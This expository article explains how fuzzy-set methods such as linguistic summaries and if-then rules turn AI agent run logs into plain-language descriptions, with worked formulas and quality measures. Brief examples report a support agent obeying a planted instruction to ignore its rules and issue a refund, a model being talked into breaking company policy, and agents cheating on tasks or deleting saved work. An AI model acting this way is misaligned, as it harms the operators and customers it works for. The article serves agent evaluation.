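# Natural-language summaries of agent behaviour: from run logs to if-then descriptions

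## How a run log becomes a written description

A natural-language summary of agent behaviour is a short text, written by a program, that describes in ordinary words what an AI agent did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "agent" to mean a system that plans and acts towards goals in a complex setting with little human help. An agent may steer a character in a video game, change airline bookings for customers or repair software. While it works, the software around it keeps a run log, which is a time-ordered record of what the agent observed and did. Papers also call this a trace, an execution trace or a trajectory. For a game program, the log may be a row of numbers per move, giving positions, energy and time. For an agent built on a language model, the log contains the instructions, each call to an outside tool with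 its result, the final answer with its grade, and often the model's written reasoning.

Few people can read such a log from end to end. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which presents a tool that draws the runs of coding agents as graphs, reports that one agent's raw logs average 15,895 lines. Loops in which an agent keeps returning to the same action are hard to spot in a log that long. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a long task can fill more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which have no bearing on any given failure.

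The usual alternative to a written description is a score, which leaves out too much about how the agent behaved. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of saved work. They also examined a benchmark of simulated airline customer service on which two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about equally, although the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy roughly four times as often. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares 60 pairs of coding agents whose success rates were within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed by a statistically clear margin on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as the number of actions or the share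 spent exploring. When the same test compared two halves of a single agent's runs, such a difference appeared only 6.4% of the time.

A written report can be shorter than the full log and more informative than the score. Many evaluators now have a second language model read the log and answer questions about it, which can be expensive for logs of a million tokens and needs checking against human judgement. The methods described here are older and more rigid. They compute numbers from the log, map the numbers to vague words such as "close" or "high", combine the words using if-then rules and put the result into prepared sentences. The same log always produces the same text, and an inspector can trace each word back to a number and a definition, but somebody has to write the definitions.

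### Words with degrees

An object either belongs to an ordinary set or does not, but many everyday words have no such sharp boundary. In *Fuzzy Sets*, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh (1965) proposed a kind of set that suits these words. A fuzzy set has a function that gives every object a membership degree, a number from 0 (not a member at all) to 1 (fully a member). For the numbers "much greater than 1", he suggested a degree of 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a definition "precise, albeit subjective". Another person might choose other figures, but once chosen, the figures fix what the word means in that system.

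A membership degree measures how well a word fits a value, and is not a probability. If a distance is "close" to degree 0.5, the word fits it only partly, but the distance itself is known exactly from the log.

A linguistic term is a word defined by a fuzzy set over a metric, which is a number computed from the log. Several terms usually share one metric, so a distance may be "close", "normal" or "far". In *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973), Zadeh gave the name "linguistic variable" to a variable whose values are words.

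Designers often give a term the shape of a trapezoid, which takes four numbers a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. The membership degree of a value x is then:

- 1, if x lies between b and c, ends included;
- (x − a) / (b − a), if x lies on the rising slope between a and b;
- (d − x) / (d − c), if x lies on the falling slope between c and d;
- 0 everywhere else.

*How linguistic descriptions of data can help to the teaching-learning process* (Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín, 2017) defines "close" as (0, 0, 4, 7) for distances in a computer game. The first two numbers are equal, so there is no rising slope. Any distance up to 4 is fully close, and any distance of 7 or more is not close. A distance of 5.5 is on the falling slope between 4 and 7, so its degree of closeness is (7 − 5.5) / (7 − 4) = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

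A sharp cut-off at 5.5 would count a distance of 5.49 as close and one of 5.51 as not close, although no player could tell the two apart. The trapezoid gives them similar degrees of closeness, 0.503 and 0.497. Ramos-Soto, Bugarín and Barro (2016), in *Fuzzy Sets Across the Natural Language Generation Pipeline*, describe the same problem on maps, where a sharp boundary can put one point in the "north" and its near neighbour in the "south".

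Even with fuzzy sets, the jump returns when the program has to print a word. In the same game, "normal" is (6, 9, 11, 14), so at a distance of 6.5 "close" and "normal" both have a degree of about 0.17. If the program prints whichever word fits best, it switches from "close" to "normal" at 6.5, where neither word fits well. Gradual membership helps only as long as the later steps keep the degree along with the word.

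### From log to sentence

The method of Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín is typical of the family, so this section follows its steps in order. Each step requires a decision from the designer and discards some information.

**Selecting the data.** The designer decides which things and events to record and how often. In a game, these might be the player's energy and the positions of the player, its opponents and the rewards. In their work on coding agents, Badertdinov and Golubev left out the models' reasoning text, so they claim to describe only the visible workflow. Later steps cannot recover anything left out here, and the loss can be serious. For example, Kirgis and colleagues note that judging whether an agent cheated on a task requires the full instructions it received, which may be scattered across the benchmark, the software around the model and the company that provides the model.

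The next step is to compute metrics from the raw log entries. The distance between two players at (x, y) and (x′, y′) is √((x − x′)² + (y − y′)²). This drops the direction, so an opponent ahead and an opponent equally far behind look the same. Counts also depend on the unit. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of how well agents get research software running, counts 10.4 shell commands per task for the model Grok-4.20, but 115.3 if one counts each operation chained inside those commands. "The agent used few commands" would be true by the first count but misleading about the amount of work. If the log consists of text, the program must also sort events into kinds before counting them, and it makes mistakes. Badertdinov and Golubev checked their sorting rules on 500 events against labels on which at least five of six language models agreed. The rules matched the labels on the main kind of action in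 82.4% of cases, but on the type of file change in only 68.8%. These errors carry into every later step, even if the words in the description are carefully defined.

**Assigning terms.** For each metric, the designer chooses a set of words and the numbers that define each word. Ramos-Soto and colleagues observe that researchers in this field have mostly set those numbers by their own judgement and asked experts only about the finished text. They would prefer to base the definitions on how people use the words. One way is to compare professionals' texts with the data they describe, as the makers of one wind-forecast system did with five forecasters to learn what they meant by "by evening". Another is to run experiments with readers. Assigning terms removes any difference between values under the flat top of the trapezoid. Distances of 1 and 4 are both "close" to degree 1, though an opponent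 one square away may be about to strike and one four squares away may not.

**Combining terms by rules.** An if-then rule states that when certain terms hold, a label or an action follows. An example is "if the opponent is close and the player's energy is low, then the situation is dangerous". Zadeh argued that statements of this form can have an exact meaning even though their words are vague, provided that someone has defined the words exactly. The designer chooses which combinations get a rule, and a combination without one may go undescribed. The designer also chooses how to calculate "and". Suppose "close" holds to degree 0.5 and "low" to degree 0.9. The minimum, which Zadeh used in 1965, gives 0.5; the product gives 0.45; the average, which Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín use, gives 0.7. If "close" holds to degree 1 and "low" to degree 0, the minimum and the product are both 0,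 but the average is 0.5, and the program would call the situation half dangerous "because energy is low" when energy is not low. Ramos-Soto and colleagues treat the choice of operator as an open problem for each application. Whichever operator is used, the result alone does not show which condition was weaker. In layered systems (built from what the literature calls computational perceptions), the result feeds further rules, so the original numbers end up several levels below the final result.

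The last step puts the results into a template, which is a set of sentences with gaps. A run has many moments, so the program first condenses them with a quantifier such as "few" or "many", and then prints something like "many situations were dangerous". The designer writes the sentences and sets the thresholds below which the program prints nothing. This step usually loses the order of events, so a run that began in danger and ended in safety can produce the same sentence as a run that went the other way. It also tends to lose how well each word fits. In a weather example, Ramos-Soto and colleagues warn that a program might call two periods "warm" although the word fits one of them much better. They suggest printing "warmish" for degrees of fit from 0.5 to 0.75 and "warm" only above that.

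A summary is always an approximation, as Zadeh wrote, and a rough one is enough for many tasks, so these losses aren't errors in themselves. They become a problem when a step discards what the reader was looking for, because the reader can't tell from the finished sentence that anything is missing.

### Describing, predicting and explaining

Readers of a report on an agent may want to know what it did, what it will do next time, or why it acted as it did. A summary of the log directly answers only the first question. For example, "Many situations were dangerous" describes recorded events, and anyone with the log and the definitions can recompute it.

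To be predictive, a description has to pass a test on runs that weren't used to write it. Some metrics that describe past runs well are poor predictors. In *DeployBench*, the two models with the longest runs, averaging 58.7 and 57.8 steps per task, did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5. Run length reflects something about how an agent works, but it is a very weak guide to whether the agent will succeed. A rule such as "when the opponent is close, the agent retreats" becomes a prediction once someone applies it to new situations and counts how often the agent retreats. Without that count, the rule only describes old runs, which may not have included the situations that matter later.

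Explaining why an agent did something takes more evidence than describing what it did. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the payment and writes a polite confirmation. A summary might correctly report that the agent issued a refund after looking up the order. But the lookup may not have caused the refund, and the payment only carried out a decision made one step earlier. To find the cause, someone has to change a step, run the agent again and see whether the outcome changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes the general point that a person or language model labelling a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely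 occurred alongside it.

Even rules that predict an agent's actions perfectly may give the wrong reason for them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so an imitation of the program could use race to predict its output fairly well, and race would then be wrongly given as the program's reason. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for models that are readable in themselves. Rules drawn from run logs can be wrong in the same way. If an agent retreats whenever its energy is low, and its energy happened to be low each time an opponent came close, then "if the opponent is close, retreat" can match every logged move and still misstate what the agent responds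 to. An agent that chooses its actions by written rules is an exception, because those rules are the reason for its actions.

How useful a summary is to someone inspecting an agent depends on whether it is true to the log, whether readers understand it, and whether it helps them find faults. Selection, counting, wording, rules and templates can each distort the summary, and readers may misunderstand it if a word such as "close" means something different to them than to the designer. A summary can also be accurate and clear without helping readers find faults. For a run with a thousand careful edits and one deleted branch, "most file changes were small" is accurate and clear, but it leaves out the deletion.

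## Formal theory of summary sentences: quantifiers and degrees of truth

Before a program prints "most file changes were small", it has to calculate how well the log supports that sentence. The fuzzy logic researcher Ronald Yager proposed a method in *A new approach to the summarization of data* (1982). His linguistic summaries consist of a summarizer (the description, here "small"), a quantity in agreement (a quantifier such as "most" or "few") and a degree of truth from 0 to 1. An optional qualifier limits the sentence to some of the records, as "long" does in "most long runs had many errors". The standard examples in this literature concern employees and their salaries, but a collection of run logs has the same structure, with one record per run and one column per metric.

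Kacprzyk, Yager and Zadrożny (2000), in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Approach to Linguistic Summaries of Databases*, developed the proposal into software that summarized the sales records of a computer retailer. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2000), in *On a Fuzzy Querying and Data Mining Interface*, suggest that a verbal summary such as "most customers are reliable" may be more useful to a manager than the statement that 65% of customers have paid at least 70% of what they owe in under ten days. The short sentence is quicker to read, but readers cannot recover the 65% from it, so its meaning depends heavily on how the designer has defined "most".

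### Computing a degree of truth

Zadeh published the usual formulas in 1983. He treated a quantifier such as "most" as a fuzzy set over proportions, so that every share from 0 to 1 gets a degree of "most-ness". Kacprzyk and his co-workers have used one definition from 2000 onwards:

- most(p) = 0, if the share p is 0.3 or less;
- most(p) = 2p − 0.6, if p lies between 0.3 and 0.8;
- most(p) = 1, if p is 0.8 or more.

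Write S(xᵢ) for the degree to which run i fits the summarizer, R(xᵢ) for the degree to which it fits the qualifier, and n for the number of runs. Then:

- truth of "Q runs are S" = Q( Σ S(xᵢ) / n )
- truth of "Q R runs are S" = Q( Σ min(R(xᵢ), S(xᵢ)) / Σ R(xᵢ) )

The first formula averages the degrees over all runs and applies the quantifier's definition to the resulting share. The second does the same for the runs that fit the qualifier, using the smaller of each run's two degrees, which is Zadeh's "and".

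Six runs serve as an example:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| "many errors" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| smaller of the two | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

For "most runs had many errors", the share is 2.5 / 6 = 0.417 and the truth is 2 × 0.417 − 0.6 = 0.23. For "most long runs had many errors", the share is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.714 and the truth is 0.83. A program that requires a truth of at least 0.6 would print only the second sentence.

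Like any membership degree, 0.83 measures how well a word suits a value under one particular definition. Here the word is "most" and the value is 71%, the share of long runs that had many errors. The definition is generous, because a share of 45% already makes a "most" sentence true to degree 0.3, although in ordinary English 45% is never "most". If the degree for "most" rose from 0 at a share of 50% to 1 at 90%, the same six runs would give 0.54 instead of 0.83.

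The truth of a summary sentence also depends on how "and" is calculated. Multiplying the two degrees instead of taking the smaller one lowers the truth of the sentence about long runs from 0.83 to 0.62. Kacprzyk and Wilbik (2009), in *Linguistic summaries of time series*, prefer the minimum because it is easy to interpret and its results agree with intuition. Exchanging the qualifier and summarizer makes a different claim about the agent, with a different degree of truth. "Most runs with many errors were long" has a truth of 1, because every run in the table is long to at least the degree that it has many errors.

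### Templates with open slots

"Q R runs are S" is a template, which Zadeh calls a "protoform". Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2010), in *Towards human consistent data driven decision support systems*, sort protoforms by how much the user leaves open. In the simplest kind, the user supplies everything except the quantifier. Given "… runs had many errors", the program computes the share and picks the quantifier that fits it best. Filling in "most runs were of … length" is harder, since the program must find a typical value. In the most open kind, the user supplies nothing, and the program tries every combination of metrics, terms and quantifiers. The sentences it finds are close to if-then rules, since "most long runs had many errors" is a weakened form of "if a run is long, it has many errors".

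Kacprzyk and Zadrożny considered a fully automatic search infeasible, so their add-on to the database program Microsoft Access relies on the user. Users define their own words in a dictionary and build candidate sentences from them, and the program computes the truth of each sentence. Users who have set the limits of "high" themselves are less likely to misread it. In place of an experimental evaluation, Kacprzyk and Zadrożny offer the working system at the retailer, which produced sentences such as "very few sales of printers are with a high commission". This shows that the method runs on real data, but not that other readers understand "very few" as the dictionary defines it.

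### True but empty sentences

A program that prints the sentences with the highest truth will favour vague ones, because replacing a summarizer with a wider word, one that fits every run at least as well, cannot lower the truth. No degree falls, so the share cannot fall, and "most" never decreases as the share grows. Suppose the designer of the six-run example replaces "many errors" with "some errors", which fits the runs to degrees 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The truth of "most runs had some errors" is then 0.9, compared with 0.23 for "many errors". The sentence "most runs took some time" would have a truth of 1.

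Kacprzyk and Wilbik demonstrated the effect on the daily prices of a Polish investment fund from January 2002 to March 2009, which they divided into 422 trends. The summary "Most trends are low in variability" had a degree of truth of 0.85. They then replaced "low" with each of three artificial words in turn. Word A covered only 0.6% of the variability scale, word B covered half of it, and word C fitted practically every value at least slightly. The degree of truth was 0.53 with A and 1 with both B and C.

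To counter this, researchers compute further measures from the definitions of the words, without using the data. For a trapezoid with corners a, b, c and d, imprecision is the fraction of the scale on which the word applies to any degree, (d − a) / range. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, specificity is one minus the area under the trapezoid, 1 − ((c + d) − (a + b)) / 2. The fund's "low" has an imprecision of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.7. "Most" has an imprecision of 0.7, since it applies to some degree from 0.3 upwards. Kacprzyk and Wilbik average the imprecision of the summarizer and the quantifier, which gives 0.55 for the sentence with "low", 0.6 for the one with B and 0.85 for the one with C.

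Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2010) describe a total score, the weighted average of truth, imprecision, covering, appropriateness and length, with weights that the designer sets or elicits from the user. Such an average does not automatically reject empty sentences. If truth and precision (one minus imprecision) count equally, the sentence with the vaguer word, B, still scores higher than the one with "low" (0.70 against 0.65). A short, precise sentence can also score well even if it is largely false. *Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* (2023), which applies linguistic summaries to a program that finds people in drone images, avoids this second problem by multiplying truth by relevance and by a factor that grows with the amount of supporting data and with brevity. A sentence with a truth of 0 therefore scores 0.

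### Sentences about very few cases

A qualifier can narrow a sentence so much that it describes almost no data. The drone paper gives the example "many high confidence detections at low elevation angles". If only one image in 10,000 comes from a low angle and the detector is confident about it, the sentence gets a high degree of truth even though "many" refers to a single image. This happens because the second formula divides by the sum of the R degrees, so the result doesn't reflect how small that sum is.

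The usual remedy is a measure called focus, or sometimes coverage. It is the average degree to which the records fit the qualifier, Σ R(xᵢ) / n. For "long" in the six-run example it is 3.5 / 6 = 0.58. Kacprzyk and Wilbik discarded every sentence with a focus below 0.1 because they were looking for general patterns and considered a sentence about 5% of the trends unrepresentative.

This filter can hide faults from someone inspecting an agent, because faults tend to be rare. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny obtained the sentence "almost all failures concern files with an extension 'ppt'" from the logs of a web server. If fewer than a tenth of the requests failed, a focus threshold of 0.1 would have deleted this sentence, the most useful one in the report. *Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* works around this by letting users assign weights to words. A user who cares about failures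 can give "low confidence" a high weight, which moves sentences about failures up the list. This works for kinds of failure the user has thought of in advance.

Focus is also a share, so it does not depend on the number of runs. The formulas give "most long runs had many errors" a truth of 0.83 whether the log holds six runs or six thousand in the same proportions. With only six runs, a single additional run that was fully long and free of errors would lower the share to 2.5 / 4.5 and the truth to 0.51. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Probabilistic Trees for the Linguistic Data Summarization*, Pérez Pupo, Alvarado Acuña and colleagues (2026) object that many methods in this field have no explicit protection against such accidents of sampling. A program can give readers of a behaviour profile some protection by printing the number of runs next to the sentence.

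### Adding time and order

The formulas so far ignore the order of the runs. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2014), in *Linguistic Summaries of Time Series*, extend the templates with time expressions such as "initially" and "recently", each of them a fuzzy set over time. The degree E(xᵢ) to which run i falls in the period enters the formula just as a qualifier does:

- truth of "E, Q runs are S" = Q( Σ min(E(xᵢ), S(xᵢ)) / Σ E(xᵢ) )

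Suppose the six runs took place in the order of the table, and that "initially" fits them to degrees 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and "recently" to degrees 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. "Initially, most runs had many errors" then has a share of 1.9 / 2.5 and a truth of 0.92. "Recently, most runs had many errors" has a share of 0.5 / 2.5 and a truth of 0. The sentence without a time word had a truth of 0.23 because it combined an early period of failure with a later period of success.

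A continuously changing price or memory reading has no natural records to count, so the program must first create them. Kacprzyk and Wilbik cut the curve into roughly straight segments and describe each by its slope, its duration and how much its values scatter. This yields sentences such as "among all short segments, most are slowly increasing". The meaning of these sentences depends on how the curve is cut. The 2009 study obtained 422 segments, while the 2014 paper obtained only 100 from prices that have the same starting value, minimum and maximum but cover almost two more years. A segment of one day also counts as much as one of 71 days, so "most segments are short", which had a truth of 1 in 2009, does not imply that the fund spent most of its days in short trends. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny address this with templates that weight segments by duration, as in "trends that took most time are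 slowly increasing".

Of their examples, the web server log is closest to an agent's run log. Each line records who requested which file and when, whether the request succeeded, how many bytes were sent and which software made the request. A log of an agent's tool calls has much the same fields. The resulting sentences include "almost all requested files are small" and "most of the requests concerning large files happen in the evening". Both describe the overall mix of requests, and describing the order of events needs another extension.

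Díaz-Hermida and Vidal (2018), in *Fuzzy quantification for linguistic data analysis and data mining*, slide a fuzzy time window along a record and compute a sentence's degree of truth at every position. For world oil production from 1965 to 2006, they computed how true it was that output had fallen or barely grown in most of the preceding five years. The resulting curve shows when the sentence held; in 1995, for example, its degree of truth passed their threshold of 0.8. They also allow one signal to be shifted against another by a fixed number of steps. With a shift of two, a program could evaluate "most slow tool calls came two steps before an error".

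A fixed shift works better for machines with a regular rhythm than for agents. An agent may retry a failed command at once or after twenty other steps, but a template with a shift of two finds only the retries that come exactly two steps later. A sentence like "the agent stopped running the tests after its first failed edit" depends on the order of particular events, which a quantifier over shares cannot express. Díaz-Hermida and Vidal describe a use of these templates that suits fault-finding well. In their example, most of an energy company's customers use more power in the morning than in the afternoon. Once a program has established this pattern, it can list the customers who fit it badly. The same method could be used to find exceptions among an agent's runs.

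### What a sum of degrees hides

Zadeh's formulas reduce the membership degrees to one total, and very different logs can have the same total. Ten runs that are each "slow" to degree 0.5 add up to 5, as do five fully slow runs and five that are not slow at all. "Most runs were slow" has a truth of 0.4 in both cases, though the first agent is moderately slow in every run and the second is fully slow in half of them and not slow in the rest.

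Small degrees of truth can also add up. If ten runs are each slow to degree 0.1, hardly anyone would call any of them slow. But the degrees sum to 1, so the share of slow runs is 0.1. That meets the threshold for "at least one run in ten was slow", which makes the sentence fully true.

Yager also devised an alternative, the ordered weighted average, which sorts the degrees from largest to smallest and gives the i-th of n degrees the weight Q(i/n) − Q((i−1)/n). With "at least one in ten" and ten runs, the largest degree gets all the weight, so the truth is a sensible 0.1.

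The problem recurs when the sentence has a qualifier. In *Fuzzy Quantifiers for Data Summarization and their Role in Granular Computing*, Glöckner and Knoll tested an extended version of the ordered average on weather images with the sentence "at least 60 percent of Southern Germany are cloudy". The method returned 0.1 for an image where the correct answer was 1, and 0.6 for another where it was 0. Clouds outside Southern Germany had influenced the result. In a report on an agent, the equivalent would be a sentence about long runs whose computed truth depended on how the short runs went. Glöckner and Knoll conclude that all the traditional methods, including Zadeh's sum, either cannot handle the interesting sentences or sometimes give obviously implausible results.

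In Glöckner's alternative, the designer defines the quantifier only for sharp sets, where every run is either slow or not and counting is therefore straightforward. A general procedure then extends the quantifier to fuzzy sets. The procedure must satisfy six axioms, which require, for example, that it return the original values on sharp sets and that "all X are Y" be exactly as true as "it is not the case that some X are not Y".

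The procedure that Glöckner and Knoll call M is one that satisfies the axioms. It uses a level of caution g between 0 and 1. At each level, runs with a degree of slowness of at least 0.5 + g/2 count as slow, runs with a degree of at most 0.5 − g/2 count as not slow, and the rest stay open. The program finds the lowest and highest truth the sentence could have across all ways of classifying the open runs as slow or not slow, then takes the value in that range nearest to 0.5. The final truth is the average of these values over all levels of caution.

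For ten half-slow runs, every run is open at every level, so the sentence "most runs were slow" could be anything from wholly false to wholly true, and M returns the midpoint, 0.5. For the five-and-five log, no run is open at any level, and M returns 0.4.

Díaz-Hermida and Vidal describe another procedure that satisfies the same axioms. It treats each degree as the chance that the run counts as slow, independently of the others, and averages the truth over all possible outcomes. The four methods give these results:

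| Data and sentence | Sum of degrees | Ordered average | Model M | Independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten half-slow runs, "most were slow" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Five slow and five not, "most were slow" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ten runs slow to degree 0.1, "at least one in ten was slow" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| The six runs, "most had many errors" | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

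All the methods agree on the second row, which has no borderline cases. In the third row, the two procedures that satisfy Glöckner's axioms differ by more than half the scale, so the axioms exclude some bad answers but don't determine a single good one. Glöckner and Knoll recommend another model, partly because it is the only standard one that gives "almost all young A's are B's" the same degree of truth whether "young" is treated as part of the quantifier or applied to the A's.

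Defenders of the older approach can reply that its formula can be replaced while the templates, words and quality measures stay the same. Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2014) list Glöckner's quantifiers among the ways to compute truth, and Glöckner and Knoll expect existing systems to use the new algorithms. Boran, Akay and Yager (2016) reviewed the available methods in *An overview of methods for linguistic summarization with fuzzy sets* and found that those based on fuzzy cardinality give consistent results. These methods keep a degree for each possible count instead of a single total. Some papers, including the 2023 drone paper, still use the plain sum, probably because anyone can check it by hand.

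For many reports the difference will not matter. In the last row of the table, all four methods give less than 0.5, so a program with a threshold of 0.6 would drop the sentence whichever method it used. The risk is greatest when many runs are borderline, or when a quantifier such as "at least one in ten" requires only a small share of runs. Printing how many runs fitted the word fully, partly and not at all would show both problems without any new theory.

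### More true sentences than anyone can read

The number of possible sentences grows very quickly with the number of metrics. *Linguistic Explanations of Black Box Deep Learning Detectors* gives a formula for a template with one metric reserved for the qualifier. With J_Q quantifiers, J_R words for the qualifier and J_k words for each other metric k, there are J_Q × J_R × Π(J_k + 1) sentences, where the added 1 is the option of leaving metric k out. With three quantifiers, three qualifier words and three other metrics of three words each, there are 3 × 3 × 4³ = 576 sentences. With four quantifiers, four qualifier words and five other metrics of four words each, there are 4 × 4 × 5⁵ = 50,000.

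In 2000, Kacprzyk and Zadrožny proposed to shrink the search with association-rule mining, which retailers used to find goods that customers buy together. An association rule has the form "records with A and B also have C". Its support is the share of all records that have A, B and C, and its confidence is the share of records with A and B that also have C. Linguistic summaries closely match this form. For "most long runs had many errors", the support is 2.5 / 6 = 0.42 and the confidence is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71, which is the same share that the formula applies "most" to.

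Adding a condition can never raise the support, so once the support of "long runs with many errors" falls below the minimum, the program can skip every longer combination that contains those conditions. However, the method looks only for conditions joined by "and", and a minimum support hides rare events just as a minimum focus does.

A modern computer can easily evaluate 50,000 sentences. The reader's attention is the tighter limit, because many of the true sentences repeat one another. Even with only three words per metric, 24 sentences about Kacprzyk and Wilbik's fund data passed the thresholds for truth and focus. Four of these described the decreasing trends as a whole and had a truth of 1: most are short, most are low in variability, most are both, and almost all are short. The first two follow from the last two, so they add no information.

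Young, Alvey and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning and Explainable AI for Multi-Objective Optimization of Spin Coated Polymers*, remove such repetition with a method they credit to Alvey, Anderson and Keller. Their program summarizes a search for good polymer coating recipes. It first drops every sentence with a degree of truth below 0.95. It then arranges the possible sentences in a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way links without loops) and works through this hierarchy to decide which ones the reader needs. Finally, a language model rewrites the remaining sentences as a readable list. The researchers divided the work this way because they trust language models to condense and format text but not to analyse large data sets.

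Their own output suggests that the rewriting also needs checking. The finished list includes a recipe with "small dilution" and one with "very small dilution" among those that gave some optimal results. According to its closing remarks, however, optimal points are achievable only with "medium to high" concentration and dilution settings. The two statements contradict each other, and only the first is in a form whose truth the program can compute.

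Pérez Pupo and colleagues, who summarized ocean data from northern Chile, give the language model less freedom. A statistical procedure finds the strongest dependencies between the variables and arranges them in trees. The root of each tree becomes a summarizer and its branches become qualifiers, so the number of candidate sentences cannot exceed the number of variables. The language model must word these sentences within a fixed grammar that allows only two forms, "Q runs are S" and "Q R runs are S". The program then computes seven quality measures for the resulting summaries, including truth. This works because every permitted sentence has a quantifier whose share the program can recompute. A free remark that something happens "only" under certain conditions has no such quantifier, so it would need its own formula before anyone could check it against the log.

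## Formal theory of layered if-then descriptions

A program can check "most long runs had many errors" because "most" refers to a proportion that anyone can recompute. If-then rules usually have no quantifier. "If the agent's protection is low and an opponent is close, then the situation is dangerous" could be a designer's definition of danger or a pattern someone found in the log. If the rule ended in an action instead, it could also be a forecast of the agent's next move. Different evidence would count against each of these readings.

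### Definitions, regularities and predictors

As a definition, the rule records a decision to count low protection and a close opponent as danger. No log can be evidence against it, since "dangerous" has no other meaning in the report. The definition can still be bad because readers use the word differently and wouldn't, for instance, call a close but harmless opponent dangerous. The designer's set of rules may also leave some combination of conditions without a label, or give one combination two labels that exclude each other. To test a definition, one compares its labels with the judgement of experts or readers and checks the rules for gaps and conflicts.

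A regularity connects things that the program measured separately, as in "if protection is low and an opponent is close, the agent loses energy within ten moves". It is wrong if the log contains counterexamples and unreliable if it rests on only a few cases. Confusing definitions with regularities produces findings that look impressive but are worthless. If the designer computed "danger" from protection and distance, a search of the log will find that low protection and close opponents go with danger, but no run could have shown otherwise.

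A predictor is a rule whose then-part names the agent's action, such as "the agent retreats". It is wrong whenever the agent does something else in a situation that wasn't used to write the rule. Fidelity measures how often the predictor is right.

The same grammar can also have other meanings. The lecture slides *Fuzzy Rule-Based Models* distinguish rules that hold "with certainty μ", where μ is a number from 0 to 1, from gradual rules of the form "the more X is A, the more Y is B". An example of a gradual rule is "the closer the opponent, the faster the agent moves". This rule compares pairs of moments, so calculating the share of moments when the opponent was close and the agent was fast doesn't test it.

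### Measuring a regularity

In ordinary logic, "if A then C" is true whenever A is false, so records where A is false can inflate a measure of how well the rule fits a log. *Fuzzy Implicative Rules* (2025) develops the fuzzy version of such rules. One common formula gives a rule the truth value min(1, 1 − a + c) on each record, where a is the degree to which the if-part holds and c is the degree to which the then-part holds. For "if a run is long, it has many errors", the six runs of the earlier example have truth values of 1, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.83. Adding 94 short runs without errors would raise the average to 0.99, although those runs contain no information about long runs. The average therefore needs to be read alongside other measures, and *Fuzzy Implicative Rules* provides generalized versions of coverage, support, confidence and weighted relative accuracy.

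Wu and Mendel (2011), in *Linguistic Summarization Using IF–THEN Rules and Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Sets*, avoid the problem by counting only the records that fit the if-part. They observe that few researchers had used linguistic summaries to produce rules such as "if X is large and Y is medium, then Z is small". They score each rule by its truth, sufficient coverage, reliability, outlier degree and simplicity.

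Write A(xᵢ) for the degree to which record i fits the if-part and C(xᵢ) for the degree to which it fits the then-part. Then:

- truth = Σ min(A(xᵢ), C(xᵢ)) / Σ A(xᵢ)
- sufficient coverage = f(r), where r is the share of records that fit both parts to some degree above 0, and f is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1
- reliability = the smaller of truth and sufficient coverage

The truth is the same share that "most" applied to in the quantified sentences, so for the six runs it is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71. Coverage is ample because four of the six runs fit both parts to some degree, so the reliability is also 0.71.

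A rule with several conditions rarely applies to much of the data, so the curve f allows a small share, such as 15%, to count as enough. Suppose f starts to rise at a share of 2% and reaches 1 at 15%. In a log of 200 runs, a rule has a truth of 0.9, but only ten runs (5%) fit both of its parts. On the lower half of the curve, f(r) = 2 × ((r − 0.02) / 0.13)², which gives 0.11. The rule's reliability is therefore also 0.11, which moves it far down the list.

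The outlier degree is more useful to someone looking for faults. It is the smaller of two numbers: 1 minus the sufficient coverage, and the larger of the truth and 1 minus the truth. It is high when a rule holds almost always or almost never and very few records fit both parts. Suppose that 120 of the 200 runs were short and that three of those deleted a saved branch. "If a run is short, it deletes a branch" has a truth of 0.025 and a sufficient coverage of 0, so its outlier degree is 0.975. The rule is false as a general statement about the agent, but it identifies three runs that somebody should read. Wu and Mendel propose the measure for picking out rules and data to inspect more closely. A minimum support of 5% would have removed the rule, because only 1.5% of the runs fit both of its parts. The method still depends on someone having recorded deletions as a metric.

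These measures give little help in comparing groups of different sizes. In *A New Quality Measure and Visualization of the Short-Quantified Sentences*, Hudec, Malovcová and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier version of the reliability measure, which they call "usefulness". They wanted to map how true the sentence "most patients are old" was in each district. In their example, 15 of 21 patients are old in one district and 540 of 770 in another. The sentence is slightly truer in the small district, but the large one deserves far more attention. An evaluator has the same difficulty when comparing an agent with 21 logged runs to one with 770.

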